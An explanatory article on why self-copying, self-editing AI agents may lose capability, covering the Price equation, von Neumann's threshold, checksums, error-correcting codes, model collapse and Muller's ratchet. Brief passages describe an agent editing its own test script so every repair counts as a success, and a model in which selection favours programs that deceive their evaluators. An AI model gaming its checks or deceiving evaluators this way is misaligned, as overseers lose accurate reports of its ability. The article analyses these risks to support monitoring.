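# Capability decline in agents that repeatedly copy and modify themselves

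## What it means for a self-modifying agent to decline

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that can change the code, instructions or learned parameters that govern its behaviour. Most current examples combine a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) with ordinary code that gives the model its instructions and carries out its commands. Such an agent can copy itself, change the copy, test it, and then keep or discard it. It can repeat this hundreds of times without a person stepping in.

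Over many repetitions, the agent may get better or worse at its work. It can get worse because most random changes to a working program do harm, and because a damaged copy sometimes scores higher than the original on a short test. Biologists were studying how populations cope with steady harmful mutations long before such agents existed, and in the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine that builds machines must always build simpler ones.

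### One round, step by step

Take an invented agent whose job is to repair faulty software. Its language model stays fixed, but it may edit the code around the model. Its developers have written a test of 100 faulty programs, and each repair either works or doesn't. One *round* goes like this:

1. The agent copies its own code into a new folder.
2. It edits the copy. Perhaps it rewrites the routine that decides how much of a file to read before attempting a repair.
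3. The edited copy attempts the 100 tasks, and a script counts the repairs that work.
4. A rule compares this count with the original's count, and the copy either replaces the original or goes in the bin.

A *version* is the agent after a given number of rounds. A *parent version* produces *child versions*, and a *lineage* is a chain of versions, each the child of the one before. The rule in step 4 is the *acceptance rule*, which determines whether a child is kept based on measured scores. For example, the rule might keep a child if it solves more tasks than its parent, or, more strictly, only if it solves at least five more. Some systems also keep an *archive* of exact earlier versions from which later rounds can restart, so the effects of a bad round can be undone.

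If the parent solves 60 of 100 tasks and the child solves 63, the child is not necessarily better. Developers care about *capability*, the score a version would get on average on fresh tasks of the intended kind, and the 63 is only an estimate of that. *Test noise* is the random difference between a measured score and the score that unlimited testing would give. If each task is an independent trial with a 60% chance of success, the standard deviation of the score is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9 tasks, so a version with a capability of 60 will usually score between 50 and 70. A child with a capability of 57 will score 63 or more roughly one time in eight. If the parent's capability is 60, the *effect of the modification* on that child, meaning the true change in capability from parent to child, is −3, even though the measured change is +3.

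The word "fresh" in the definition of capability also matters, because an edit that hard-codes the names of files in the 100 test programs would raise the test score without helping on any other program. Capability is always relative to a particular kind of task. Von Neumann (1966) argued in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* that nobody can call an automaton good or bad, fast or slow, without naming the milieu in which it operates. For example, he said it is meaningless to ask how fast a computing machine is without specifying the problems it will get.

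### Two opposed expectations

Many people would expect a self-copying agent to decay like a photocopy of a photocopy. Each copy adds a few flaws, the next copy inherits them, and the machine can't restore the lost detail. Population geneticists have studied this problem in several forms. *Mutation load* is the loss of average fitness caused by harmful mutations that keep arising as selection removes them. *Muller's ratchet* is the stepwise, irreversible loss of the least-mutated class in a finite population without recombination (the mixing of genes from two parents). The *error threshold* is the mutation rate above which selection can no longer keep the best type in a population.

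An agent that discards its bad copies ought to improve rather than decline, for the same reason that selective breeding improves crops. Plant breeders also work with random variation, much of it bad, but they discard the poor plants and sow seed from the good ones.

If an agent tests its modified copies perfectly and keeps only those better than their parent, capability can never fall, however rare good modifications are. Without a test, every child replaces its parent, and capability falls whenever the average modification is harmful. Real agents are between these extremes because they have a test, but it is noisy.

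Applying the biological results to agents takes some care, because *fitness* has two meanings. In biology, it is an organism's expected number of offspring. In evolutionary computation, where programmers breed solutions to a problem by copying and varying them, it is the score the program uses to select candidates. Neither is the same as capability, because a version of an agent can have many children after getting lucky on the test.

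### Von Neumann's threshold of complication

In the last of five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann described two states of mind in which opposite claims about machines that build machines seem obvious. Someone looking at machine tools concludes that a builder must be more complicated than what it builds, because it must contain a complete description of the product and rules for assembling it. Someone looking at living things sees organisms making others like themselves and, over generations, more elaborate ones. Arthur Burks later edited the lectures for a 1966 book, together with a longer, unfinished manuscript that works out the design of one such machine in detail.

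Von Neumann's solution was to design a machine that builds copies of itself from simple parts. The parts come in a dozen or so kinds and float about in large numbers in a container. Machine A, the constructor, takes a description of any machine X, collects the parts and builds X, using up the description as it goes. Machine B takes a description and makes two copies of it. Machine C, the controller, runs B, then runs A on one of the two copies, then attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and releases it. When A + B + C is given a description of itself, it builds another A + B + C that carries the same description, so the offspring is as complicated as its parent. If the description also covers another device D, the offspring includes D as well.

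Von Neumann concluded from this that complication is "degenerative below a certain minimum level". Machines with too few parts can only make simpler machines, while those above the minimum can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts but admitted that he had no good estimate. He also had no proper definition of complication, by which he meant something like the ability to do difficult and involved things, and he used the number of parts as a very crude measure of it. He had already described the threshold briefly in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a paper he presented in September 1948.

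The design allows for mutation. A random change to the constructor, the copier or the controller usually stops the assembly from reproducing, but if the change is in the part of the description that covers D, the lineage continues with an altered D. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, interprets the threshold mainly as a condition for this kind of heritable change, because self-copying alone is easy (a growing crystal does it) and von Neumann wanted to know what evolution requires.

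The repair agent has the same two-part structure, since the computer can copy its code without interpreting it and can also run it. An edit that breaks the copying or editing routine obviously fails, because it ends the lineage at once. Flaws can accumulate only if the agent still works well enough to pass them on, as it does when an edit makes the repair routine slightly worse.

The old objection that machines can only make simpler machines fails, but a given agent still may or may not improve. Von Neumann treated it as a separate question whether construction could progress from less efficient automata to more efficient ones. He thought any answer would have limited value until someone defined "efficient" more exactly. For an agent with a defined kind of task, capability can serve as that definition, and whether the agent improves becomes a question of arithmetic.

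### The Price equation

The arithmetic comes from George R. Price, whose *Selection and Covariance* (1970) announced a mathematical treatment of selection in general, with genetics as one application. The derivation below follows *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012), but replaces organisms with versions of an agent.

Start with a set of versions that have just taken the test, and end with their children, before those children take it. For each version *i*:

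- *qᵢ* is its share of the starting set, and *zᵢ* is its capability;
- *q′ᵢ* is the share of all the children that descend from version *i*;
- *z′ᵢ* is the average capability of those children.

The mean capability is *Z* = Σ *qᵢzᵢ* at the start and *Z′* = Σ *q′ᵢz′ᵢ* at the end, where Σ means "add up over all versions". Now bring in a third quantity, Σ *q′ᵢzᵢ*. This is the mean the children would have if every child were an exact copy of its parent. Adding it and subtracting it again changes nothing, so

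*Z′* − *Z* = (Σ *q′ᵢzᵢ* − Σ *qᵢzᵢ*) + (Σ *q′ᵢz′ᵢ* − Σ *q′ᵢzᵢ*)

and, after collecting terms,

*Z′* − *Z* = Σ (*q′ᵢ* − *qᵢ*) *zᵢ* + Σ *q′ᵢ* (*z′ᵢ* − *zᵢ*).

The first sum is the selection term, which is positive when the more capable versions have more than their share of the children. The second is the transmission term, which covers whatever happens between parent and child: copying errors, failed edits and successful edits.

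Here is a case with three versions, equally common at the start, which have ten children between them.

| Version | Capability | Share at start | Children | Share of children | Average capability of its children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1/3 | 2 | 0.2 | 51 |
| 2 | 60 | 1/3 | 4 | 0.4 | 58 |
| 3 | 70 | 1/3 | 4 | 0.4 | 64 |

The starting mean is 60. If all the children had been exact copies, their mean would have been 0.2 × 50 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 70 = 62, so selection adds 2 points. The modifications changed the three families by +1, −2 and −6 points, and 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −3, so modification removes 3. The children's mean is 59, so the agents got worse overall despite the gain from selection.

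The unweighted average of the three changes is only −2.3. The transmission term is more negative because it weights each change by the number of children, and the versions with the most children had the largest declines. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) makes the same point about organisms: a parent that reproduces little contributes little to the average change between parent and offspring. The selection term would have risen to +10 if version 3 had produced all ten children. Test noise reduces this term because the rule assigns children by score, and scores only partly follow capability.

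Biologists mostly write the equation in another form. If *wᵢ* is the number of children of version *i* and *W* is the average number per version, then

*W* (*Z′* − *Z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*),

where Cov is the covariance (a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together), E is the average over the starting set and Δ*z* is the change from parent to child. In the example *W* is 10/3, the covariance is 6.67 and the last term is −10. Dividing by *W* gives +2 and −3 again.

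The derivation of Price's equation doesn't depend on how agents or organisms work, and some critics consider this a flaw. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call the equation the mathematical equivalent of a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compare it to Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you should score one more goal than your opponent. Frank accepts the word "tautology" but replies that much of mathematics is writing the same quantity in a more useful way. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, likewise values the equation more as a general theory of selection than as a predictor of change. The criticism matters little for someone checking an agent, because although the equation can't forecast whether the agent will decline, any decline must appear in one of its two terms.

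Many agents run as a single lineage, with one parent and one child per round. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends Price's split to algorithms that update a single set of parameters, and for a keep-or-discard agent a close relative of it takes one line. Let *d* be the effect of a modification, and let *a* be 1 if the rule keeps the child and 0 if it doesn't. The lineage then moves by *a* × *d*, and on average

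mean(*a* × *d*) = mean(*a*) × mean(*d*) + Cov(*a*, *d*).

Suppose that out of every ten modifications, one adds 5 points, three change nothing and six remove 3 points each, and that the rule keeps 75% of the helpful ones, 50% of the neutral ones and 30% of the harmful ones. The average effect is then −1.3 points, and the rule keeps 40.5% of modifications overall. The product of these means is about −0.53 and the covariance is about +0.36, so the lineage loses about 0.17 points per round, even though the rule keeps helpful modifications much more often than harmful ones. If the rule kept only 20% of the harmful modifications, the lineage's capability would stay roughly the same, and at 10% it would gain about 0.2 points per round.

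Judging a real system requires measuring how accurately the agent copies itself, what share of its modifications are harmful and how harmful they are, how often the acceptance rule lets harmful ones through, and how many versions are kept. It also requires checking whether these numbers stay constant from round to round.

### Decline, plateau and slower gain

The effects of selection and modification often change over time, so measuring them in one round reveals little about the hundredth. Suppose mean capability starts at 60, and in the first round selection adds 2 points while modification removes 3. If both effects stay fixed, the mean falls by one point per round, reaches 40 after twenty rounds, and keeps falling. But modification may remove more points from more capable agents. If it removes 5% of the current mean each round, the first round is identical, but the loss shrinks as the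 mean falls. At a mean of 40, modification would remove only 2 points, which selection would restore, so the decline slows and levels off at 40.

*A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) states that the Price equation cannot be applied repeatedly using only the means, because the next round depends on the whole distribution of types. For example, if all versions are equally capable, selection cannot change their average capability. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows this dependence by substituting fitness for the trait value *z*. The selection term then equals the variance of fitness divided by its mean, which is never negative. Average fitness therefore cannot fall without mutation, but mutation removes that guarantee.

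An agent declines when the two terms add up to less than zero round after round. It is on a plateau when they add up to zero, and its gain is slowing when the sum is positive but shrinking, as when successive rounds add 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. Developers who see a plateau should find out its cause. The agent may have run out of improvements and be rejecting nearly everything it tries, or it may be accepting helpful and harmful modifications whose effects cancel out. A more accurate test could raise the agent's capability in the second case but would do little in the first.

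An agent's score can also drop without any decline in its capability. If developers pick the highest scorer out of twenty versions, luck probably raised its score, so the score will tend to drop on fresh tasks even though the agent hasn't changed.

### Loss of capability and change of goals

Suppose a late version of the repair agent fixes 40% of fresh faulty programs where its ancestor fixed 60%. An edit may have damaged its file search, so that it can no longer find the faulty lines. Or an edit may have rewritten its instructions, so that it now aims for the shortest possible patch and leaves the fault half repaired. Both cases count as a fall in capability as defined above, because the agent does worse on the intended tasks, but only in the first has it lost an ability. A developer can tell them apart by restoring the original instructions and running the test again. If the score returns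 to 60%, the agent had the ability all along. This check works only when the goal is written in text that someone can restore. Telling the two cases apart is much harder when a modification has altered the model's learned parameters.

Goals can also shift while scores go up. An agent that edits the script in step 3 to count every repair as a success will score 100 without getting better at repairs. Harris therefore distinguishes a program's fitness, which in his model is the computing power people grant to its descendants, from its usefulness to those people. He finds that if deceiving the evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, selection will favour programs that are both capable and deceptive.

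## Checking how exactly an agent is copied

When a child version does worse than its parent, the edit may have caused the loss, or the child may differ from its parent in some way that nobody intended. Both changes fall into the transmission term of the Price equation, but they need different fixes. Before judging the edits, a developer has to know which parts of the agent the process copies bit for bit and which it generates again.

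For the software-repair agent, the parts might divide like this:

| Part | How the child gets it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | The computer copies the files | Compare the files before the edit |
| Model parameters on the developers' own computer | Parent and child read the same file | Compare the file with a stored reference |
| Model that an outside company runs | The company supplies it and may replace it | Record the exact model version and rerun a fixed set of tasks |
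| Software libraries | An installer downloads them again | Fix the version numbers |
| Notes from earlier rounds | The model summarises the parent's notes | Keep the original notes |
| Retrained model parameters | A training run produces them from the parent's outputs | Test on fresh tasks |

Copying errors are most likely to build up in the notes, because the model summarises a summary each time. Even exact copies of an agent may produce different repairs, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. These differences are test noise, because the copies have the same capability.

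Some faults pass from parent to child without appearing in the files that a developer compares. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of machines that build copies of themselves, quotes two warnings about such faults. Chris Phoenix pointed out that a faulty robot arm might build arms with the same fault even though the blueprint never changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared these faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change to DNA. The repair agent could have the same problem. If the parent prepares the child's notes with a file reader that stops after 1,000 lines, the child could inherit shortened notes even though its code matches its parent's exactly.

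### Checksums and error-correcting codes

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from the contents of a file. The program computes it before copying and again from the copy, and if the two numbers differ, the copy is damaged. The simplest version is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of 1s even. The bits 1011 contain three 1s, so the parity bit is 1. If one bit flips, the count becomes odd and the error is detected, but if two flip, the count stays even and the error is missed. Longer checksums miss far fewer errors. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits, so a randomly damaged file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching the original's checksum.

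For a self-modifying agent, this comparison should come after copying and before editing. The checksums should differ after the edit, and a file-by-file comparison shows which files changed. If the agent reports that it rewrote one routine but three files have changed, the developers have two changes to investigate. The reference checksums should be stored somewhere the agent can't write to, or an edit could replace them along with the files.

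Freitas and Merkle describe a stricter check in which a robot computes a checksum of its own program and stops building, or even destroys itself, if the result is wrong. Checking a whole agent this way would prevent it from modifying itself, but developers could still check the parts that should never change, such as the copying routine and the test script.

An error-correcting code repairs damage as well as detecting it. The simplest one stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. Suppose the agent's code fills one megabyte, or 8 million bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during copying. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben) gives that error rate as typical for spacecraft communications.

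- A single unprotected copy has 8 wrong bits on average, and only about one copy in 3,000 is flawless.
- With three copies and a vote, a bit comes out wrong only if at least two of its three copies flip. The chance is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². Over 8 million bits that makes 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one faulty file in about 42,000.
- If the developers add a 32-bit checksum, a randomly damaged file matches it by accident once in 4.3 billion cases. The chance of an undetected error falls to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ per round, or six in a trillion over a thousand rounds.

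Better codes correct more errors with less storage than keeping three copies of everything. They rely on the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions in which two valid codewords differ. In the three-copy code, the only codewords are 000 and 111, which differ in three places, so a word with one flipped bit is still closer to the right codeword than to the wrong one. In general, a code can correct *e* errors per codeword if any two codewords differ in at least 2*e* + 1 places.

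Ellery and Eiben discuss a Reed–Solomon code from the spacecraft standards. It adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data, which takes 14% more space, and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols in each resulting block of 255. If each symbol has eight bits and each bit has the same one-in-a-million chance of flipping, the chance that any block of the one-megabyte file is beyond repair is about 10⁻⁵⁷.

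These calculations assume that errors occur randomly and independently. But three copies on the same failing disk may all be lost at once, and a bug in the copying program can damage every copy in the same way. An error-correcting code also protects whatever data the agent encodes, including any harmful edits.

### The dispute over digital mutation

Some writers conclude that digital agents need not mutate. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future of AI, argued in 2012 that space probes could copy themselves across the galaxy and still carry out their original instructions. In a passage that Remmelt Ellen quotes to dispute it, Shulman wrote that redundant copies and error-correcting codes make substantive mutation "many orders of magnitude less likely than in Earthly life". A commenter on Ellen's essay *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* went further and claimed that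 a well-designed AI could expect about zero corruptions before the heat death of the universe.

Stored files can be copied more accurately than DNA. Ellery and Eiben put the average copying error rate of human DNA at about 10⁻⁸, while space systems routinely reach one error per 10⁹ bits. A designer can lower that rate almost at will, and the extra coding required grows only linearly as the error rate falls exponentially.

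Ellen and Forrest Landry, whose arguments Ellen has summarised in many posts, say that codes address only a small part of the problem. Their main concern is whether an advanced AI could stay safe for humans over very long periods, but several of their points also apply to capability.

Ellen's main point is that newly learned behaviour has no correct original to check against. A code restores a file using structure that someone built into it, and a checksum compares the file with a reference. Ellen therefore sees a contradiction in Shulman's probes, which must be adaptable enough to found new civilisations while checking their code against old copies. Ellen also argues that correcting errors at one layer of a system does little to find errors at the next layer up. For example, a code can guarantee that the repair agent's child received the file-search routine exactly as written, but it can't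 show whether the routine searches in the right place.

They also argue that running a program on hardware has physical side effects, and that its actions change the world outside the computer, which later supplies its inputs. Ellen argues that no system can track all these effects, because the monitoring code must be larger than the code it monitors and has effects of its own. Small effects can also grow before anyone corrects them. Another argument is that a design that allowed its code to vary might gain an advantage over a rival that kept its code fixed.

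Shulman replied that his critics had overstated the role of codes in his argument. He wrote that codes let the same program remain available for eons to evaluate later changes, but that they "don't cover all changes that could derive from learning". He added that learned changes might be stable for other reasons. The two sides agree about what codes do but disagree about whether a fixed program can judge new behaviour well enough.

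Another response is to freeze a core that supervises the parts that can change. The repair agent's developers could protect the test script and copying routine while leaving the search routine editable. The test script would stay unchanged for a thousand rounds, but its scores would be as noisy as before.

Linda Linsefors, an organiser of the AI Safety Camp research programme, took a position between the two. A commenter had argued that coding can make errors as rare as anyone likes, and that natural selection cannot act without variation. Linsefors replied that the big question is whether error rates can fall far enough when they include randomness from interacting with the environment. She added that a small change in an intelligent system's motivation may cause a large shift in its behaviour, so variation need not come in small steps. Both thought the timescale mattered, and Linsefors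 wanted someone to investigate whether the process could be slowed enough to stop being a problem.

In their design for self-copying robots on the Moon, Ellery and Eiben treat learning as a source of change separate from copying errors. They want the robots to build more robots from local materials without evolving, and they plan for a population of up to about a million. Besides error-correcting codes, they propose fixing the weights of the robots' neural networks so that the robots can't learn, and preventing the robots from sending messages to one another. They also consider the possibility that the codes only slow evolution, since a large enough population will eventually produce a copying error.

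None of these writers measured how often learning or the environment produces harmful changes, which matters more to a developer than whether the rate is exactly zero. In a hundred rounds, the repair agent makes a hundred deliberate edits, while a good error-correcting code leaves practically no storage errors, so almost all of the agent's harmful changes will come from the edits. Landry and Ellen's claim that error correction can't guarantee long-term safety doesn't imply that this agent will lose ability, because it can also test and reject what it has learned.

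Exact copying also helps an agent improve. Drawing on the Price equation, Yudkowsky's 2007 post *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* lists high-fidelity inheritance among the conditions for selection to have large cumulative effects. Without it, an agent loses old gains as it makes new ones. If inexact copying loses a tenth of the agent's accumulated gains each round and an edit then adds one point, the agent will level off 10 points above where it started.

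### Copying by retraining

Some agents pass on their abilities through training instead of copying. The parent attempts many tasks, and developers train the child's model on the parent's outputs. The child's parameters are new, so comparing its checksum with the parent's would be pointless. Many developers already train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", as *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes, but they may do so only once. Repeating this over many generations can cause *model collapse*, a progressive loss of quality or variety in models that learn from earlier models' outputs.

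*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the basic loop. A model learns from real data and generates synthetic data, the next model learns from that synthetic data, and so on. The simplest example uses a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has two parameters: the mean *μ* and the variance *σ*², which measures how widely values spread around the mean.

In each generation, draw *n* values *x₁*, …, *xₙ* from the current curve. Their average, *x̄*, becomes the new mean, and the new variance is

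*σ*²(new) = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)².

To find its expected value, rewrite the sum as

Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² = Σ (*xᵢ* − *μ*)² − *n*(*x̄* − *μ*)².

Each of the *n* terms in the first sum on the right has expected value *σ*², which gives *nσ*² altogether. The average of *n* independent values has variance *σ*²/*n*, so the last term has expected value *n* × *σ*²/*n* = *σ*². The difference is (*n* − 1)*σ*², and dividing by *n* gives

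E[*σ*²(new)] = *σ*² (1 − 1/*n*).

The variance shrinks because the new curve centres on the sample's own average, and the values always lie closer to that average than to the true mean. After *t* generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ times the original:

| Samples per generation | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
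| 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Statisticians often divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n* to remove this bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks, because a few runs with very large variances raise the average. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations with the correction. Without the correction it keeps about 13%, compared with the average of 37% in the table.

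The mean also drifts. In each generation it moves by a random amount with variance *σ*²/*n*, and these movements add up to an expected squared drift equal to the variance lost. After 100 generations of 100 samples, the expected squared drift is 63% of the original variance, so the narrowed curve is typically centered about 0.8 original standard deviations from the original mean.

For a repair agent, lost variance would mean fewer ways of attempting a repair. Suppose the parent uses a technique in 1% of its repairs and the child learns from 200 of those repairs. The chance that none of the 200 contains the technique is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the child has no other source for the technique, its own repairs won't include it, and its descendants will have nothing to learn it from. Those agents would then be unable to solve the few tasks that need the technique, but their average score may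 hardly change, or may even rise if the technique often fails.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error. Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples, functional expressivity error arises when the model can't represent the true distribution, and functional approximation error comes from imperfect training. More samples reduce only the first. For example, a Gaussian fitted to data with two separate peaks will cover the gap between them no matter how many data points are used.

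### Experiments on model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They further trained OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the trained model passages of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from those articles and had it generate the next 64. They trained the next generation of the model on these outputs, which formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original.

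The experiment measured performance by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The first round of training on real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In one example, by the ninth generation a passage about medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

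Performance fell only slightly when a random 10% of the original articles stayed in each generation's training data. The models trained this way also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original articles. The model was tiny by current standards, and nobody tested its outputs before training on them. The experiment shows what retraining on unselected outputs can do, but not how fast a modern agent that discards its failed attempts would decline.

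Later researchers found related problems in other kinds of model. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, cites studies of image generators that collapse visibly and of code-writing models that get worse under recursive self-training. It also describes language models that lose factual accuracy but stay fluent, which makes the damage easy to overlook. The losses can be concentrated in rare cases, so developers have reason to test unusual tasks separately instead of relying on an average score.

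Collapse can widen the range of a model's outputs instead of narrowing it. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. In an example with only 10% fresh real data per generation, the outputs spread progressively further apart as errors accumulated. A developer who watched only for falling variety would miss this kind of collapse.

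The starting point of each generation's training also matters. *SIGMA* (2026) compares two arrangements for language models. In one, every generation trains from the same base model and only the synthetic data changes. In the other, each model also inherits its predecessor's parameters, so changes can accumulate in the parameters as well as in the data. Restarting the repair agent from the same base model each time would keep that model an exact copy and limit inherited damage to the training examples.

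### Keeping the original data

In the Gaussian example, the variance vanishes because each generation throws away the data that came before. Suppose instead that the developers keep everything, add *n* new values each generation, and refit the curve to the whole collection. In generation *t*, the new values make up only 1/*t* of the data, so a chance deviation in their average moves the fitted mean by only 1/*t* as much. The expected squared movement is therefore at most *σ*²/(*nt*²), where *σ*² is now the original variance. Adding up all the generations gives at most

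(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = (*σ*²/*n*) × π²/6,

and π²/6 is about 1.64. Since the expected squared drift still equals the expected loss of variance, a curve fitted to 100 values per generation keeps at least 98.3% of its variance on average, however long the process continues.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In their setting, if the data is replaced each generation, the test error after n generations is n times its initial value. If synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data, the error never exceeds π²/6 times its initial value. In their experiments with small language models trained on children's stories, diffusion models of molecules, and image models of faces, replacing the data also made performance worse over the generations, while accumulating it avoided collapse.

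The guarantee requires a training set that grows every generation, so each model takes more computation to train. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues (2025) limited this by letting data accumulate but training each model on a sample of fixed size. Performance got worse slowly, without the rapid decline they saw when they replaced the data.

Developers can also mix fresh real data into every generation. Let *α* be the share of real values in a Gaussian's training set and *M* the expected squared drift of its mean. The synthetic values carry over only a share 1 − *α* of the old drift, so the next generation's drift is

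*M*(new) = (1 − *α*)²*M* + [*σ*² − (1 − *α*)*M*]/*n*.

Setting *M*(new) equal to *M* gives the level at which the drift settles:

*M* = *σ*² / [*n*(1 − (1 − *α*)²) + 1 − *α*].

If one of the 100 values in each generation is a fresh real value, the expected variance levels off at about 66% of the original instead of falling to zero. With ten real values, it levels off at about 95%. This agrees with the claim in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively, although in this example 1% still leaves about a third of the variance missing. Reusing the same few real values in every generation would protect less well, because the curve would keep returning to the peculiarities of those values.

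In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly moved from asking whether collapse is inevitable to studying when it occurs. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and how the training set grows. It also cites a 2025 result by Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. They proved that without those conditions, models can collapse quickly even when the original data is still in the training set.

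Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* notes that collapse is commonly described as a decline that continues until a model is useless, but defines it as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. An error that settles at 1.64 times its initial value clearly isn't collapse by the first definition, but it may be by the second, since a model trained on the same amount of natural data would do better. A developer who wants the agent to improve has reason to prefer the second, stricter definition.

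Most of these results concern models that learn from unselected outputs, whereas a repair agent can run each repair and keep only those that work. The test then adds information from outside the model, and the child may surpass its parent. But *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 finding that biased sample selection can accelerate collapse. If the repair agent's test contains mostly short programs, most of its successful repairs will be to short programs, and each retraining could make it worse at long programs while its test score rises.

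## Working out how much harmful change selection can remove

When a computer copies an agent's files exactly, nearly all harmful changes come from the agent's own edits, and selection has to remove them. Population geneticists have calculated how much harm selection can remove from organisms that reproduce asexually, whose offspring inherit everything from one parent, as a child version of an agent does.

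Most of these calculations assume a population of *N* individuals. In each generation, the parents produce children in proportion to their fitness, the children acquire new mutations, and the parents die. An agent system that worked this way would keep *N* versions, make more children from the higher-scoring ones, edit every child, and delete every parent. Few developers would delete every parent, and keeping some of them changes the results a great deal.

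### Mutation load

Let *U* be the average number of new harmful mutations per child. If the mutations occur independently, the number per child follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a child has none is exp(−*U*), where exp(*x*) means 2.718… raised to the power *x*.

Now let *p₀* be the share of the population that carries no harmful mutations. Set the fitness of these individuals to 1, and let *W* be the mean fitness of the whole population. The mutation-free individuals produce a share *p₀*/*W* of all children, and a fraction exp(−*U*) of those children stay mutation-free. If no mutation ever reverses an earlier one,

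*p₀*(new) = *p₀* exp(−*U*) / *W*.

Once the share *p₀* settles at a constant value above zero, it cancels and *W* = exp(−*U*). In *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift*, Baake and Gabriel trace a more general form of this equation to J. B. S. Haldane's work in 1928. Mean fitness settles at 61% of the best with half a harmful mutation per child, 37% with one, and 14% with two.

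This result does not depend on how much harm each mutation does. Suppose each mutation multiplies fitness by 1 − *s*, so that *s* = 0.2 means a loss of 20%. Selection removes severe mutations faster than mild ones, so mild ones accumulate more. The average individual carries *U*/*s* mutations. For *U* = 0.5, that is 2.5 mutations at *s* = 0.2 and 10 at *s* = 0.05, but mean fitness is the same in both populations.

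Mean fitness falls more slowly when each mutation does less harm (smaller *s*), even though it eventually reaches the same level. In a population that starts without mutations, mean fitness after *t* generations is exp(−*U*[1 − (1 − *s*)ᵗ]). With a harmful mutation rate of *U* = 0.5, it drops to 64% after ten generations when *s* = 0.2 but only to 82% when *s* = 0.05, and in both cases it eventually approaches 61%. A short trial therefore underestimates the eventual loss from mildly harmful mutations.

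Fitness here means a share of the children, so the agents' average capability depends on how the developers allot children. If they allot them in proportion to capability and the best version repairs 60 of 100 programs, the average version will repair about 36. If they instead allot them in proportion to the square of capability, and each harmful edit removes 5% of a version's capability, the average version will repair about 46. In either case the best version still exists, and the developers can use it if they can identify it.

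### Muller's ratchet

The load calculation assumes an infinite population, so the mutation-free class can shrink but never disappear. In a real population, that class may contain only a few individuals, and chance can eliminate them all in a single generation. The best remaining individuals then carry one harmful mutation, and the population cannot recover the mutation-free class unless another mutation reverses the harmful one. Later the one-mutation class disappears in the same way. Hermann Muller described the process in 1964, and John Haigh gave it its standard mathematical form in 1978.

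Because the number of mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution with mean *U*/*s*, the expected size of the best class is

*n₀* = *N* exp(−*U*/*s*).

*Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations* (2013) singles out this number because fluctuations in it are what eventually make the ratchet "click", meaning that the population loses its best class. Here are the values for *N* = 1,000 and *U* = 0.5:

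| Fitness lost per mutation (*s*) | Average mutations per individual | Expected size of best class (*n₀*) | *n₀* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 368 | 184 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 82 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

With an expected size of 0.05, the mutation-free class can't persist. Mutations that reduce fitness by 5% therefore accumulate in this population, while those that reduce it by 20% hardly ever do. Fourteen clicks at 5% each would cut the fitness of the best individuals by half. For the expected number of mutation-free individuals to reach one at *s* = 0.05, the population would need about 22,000 members.

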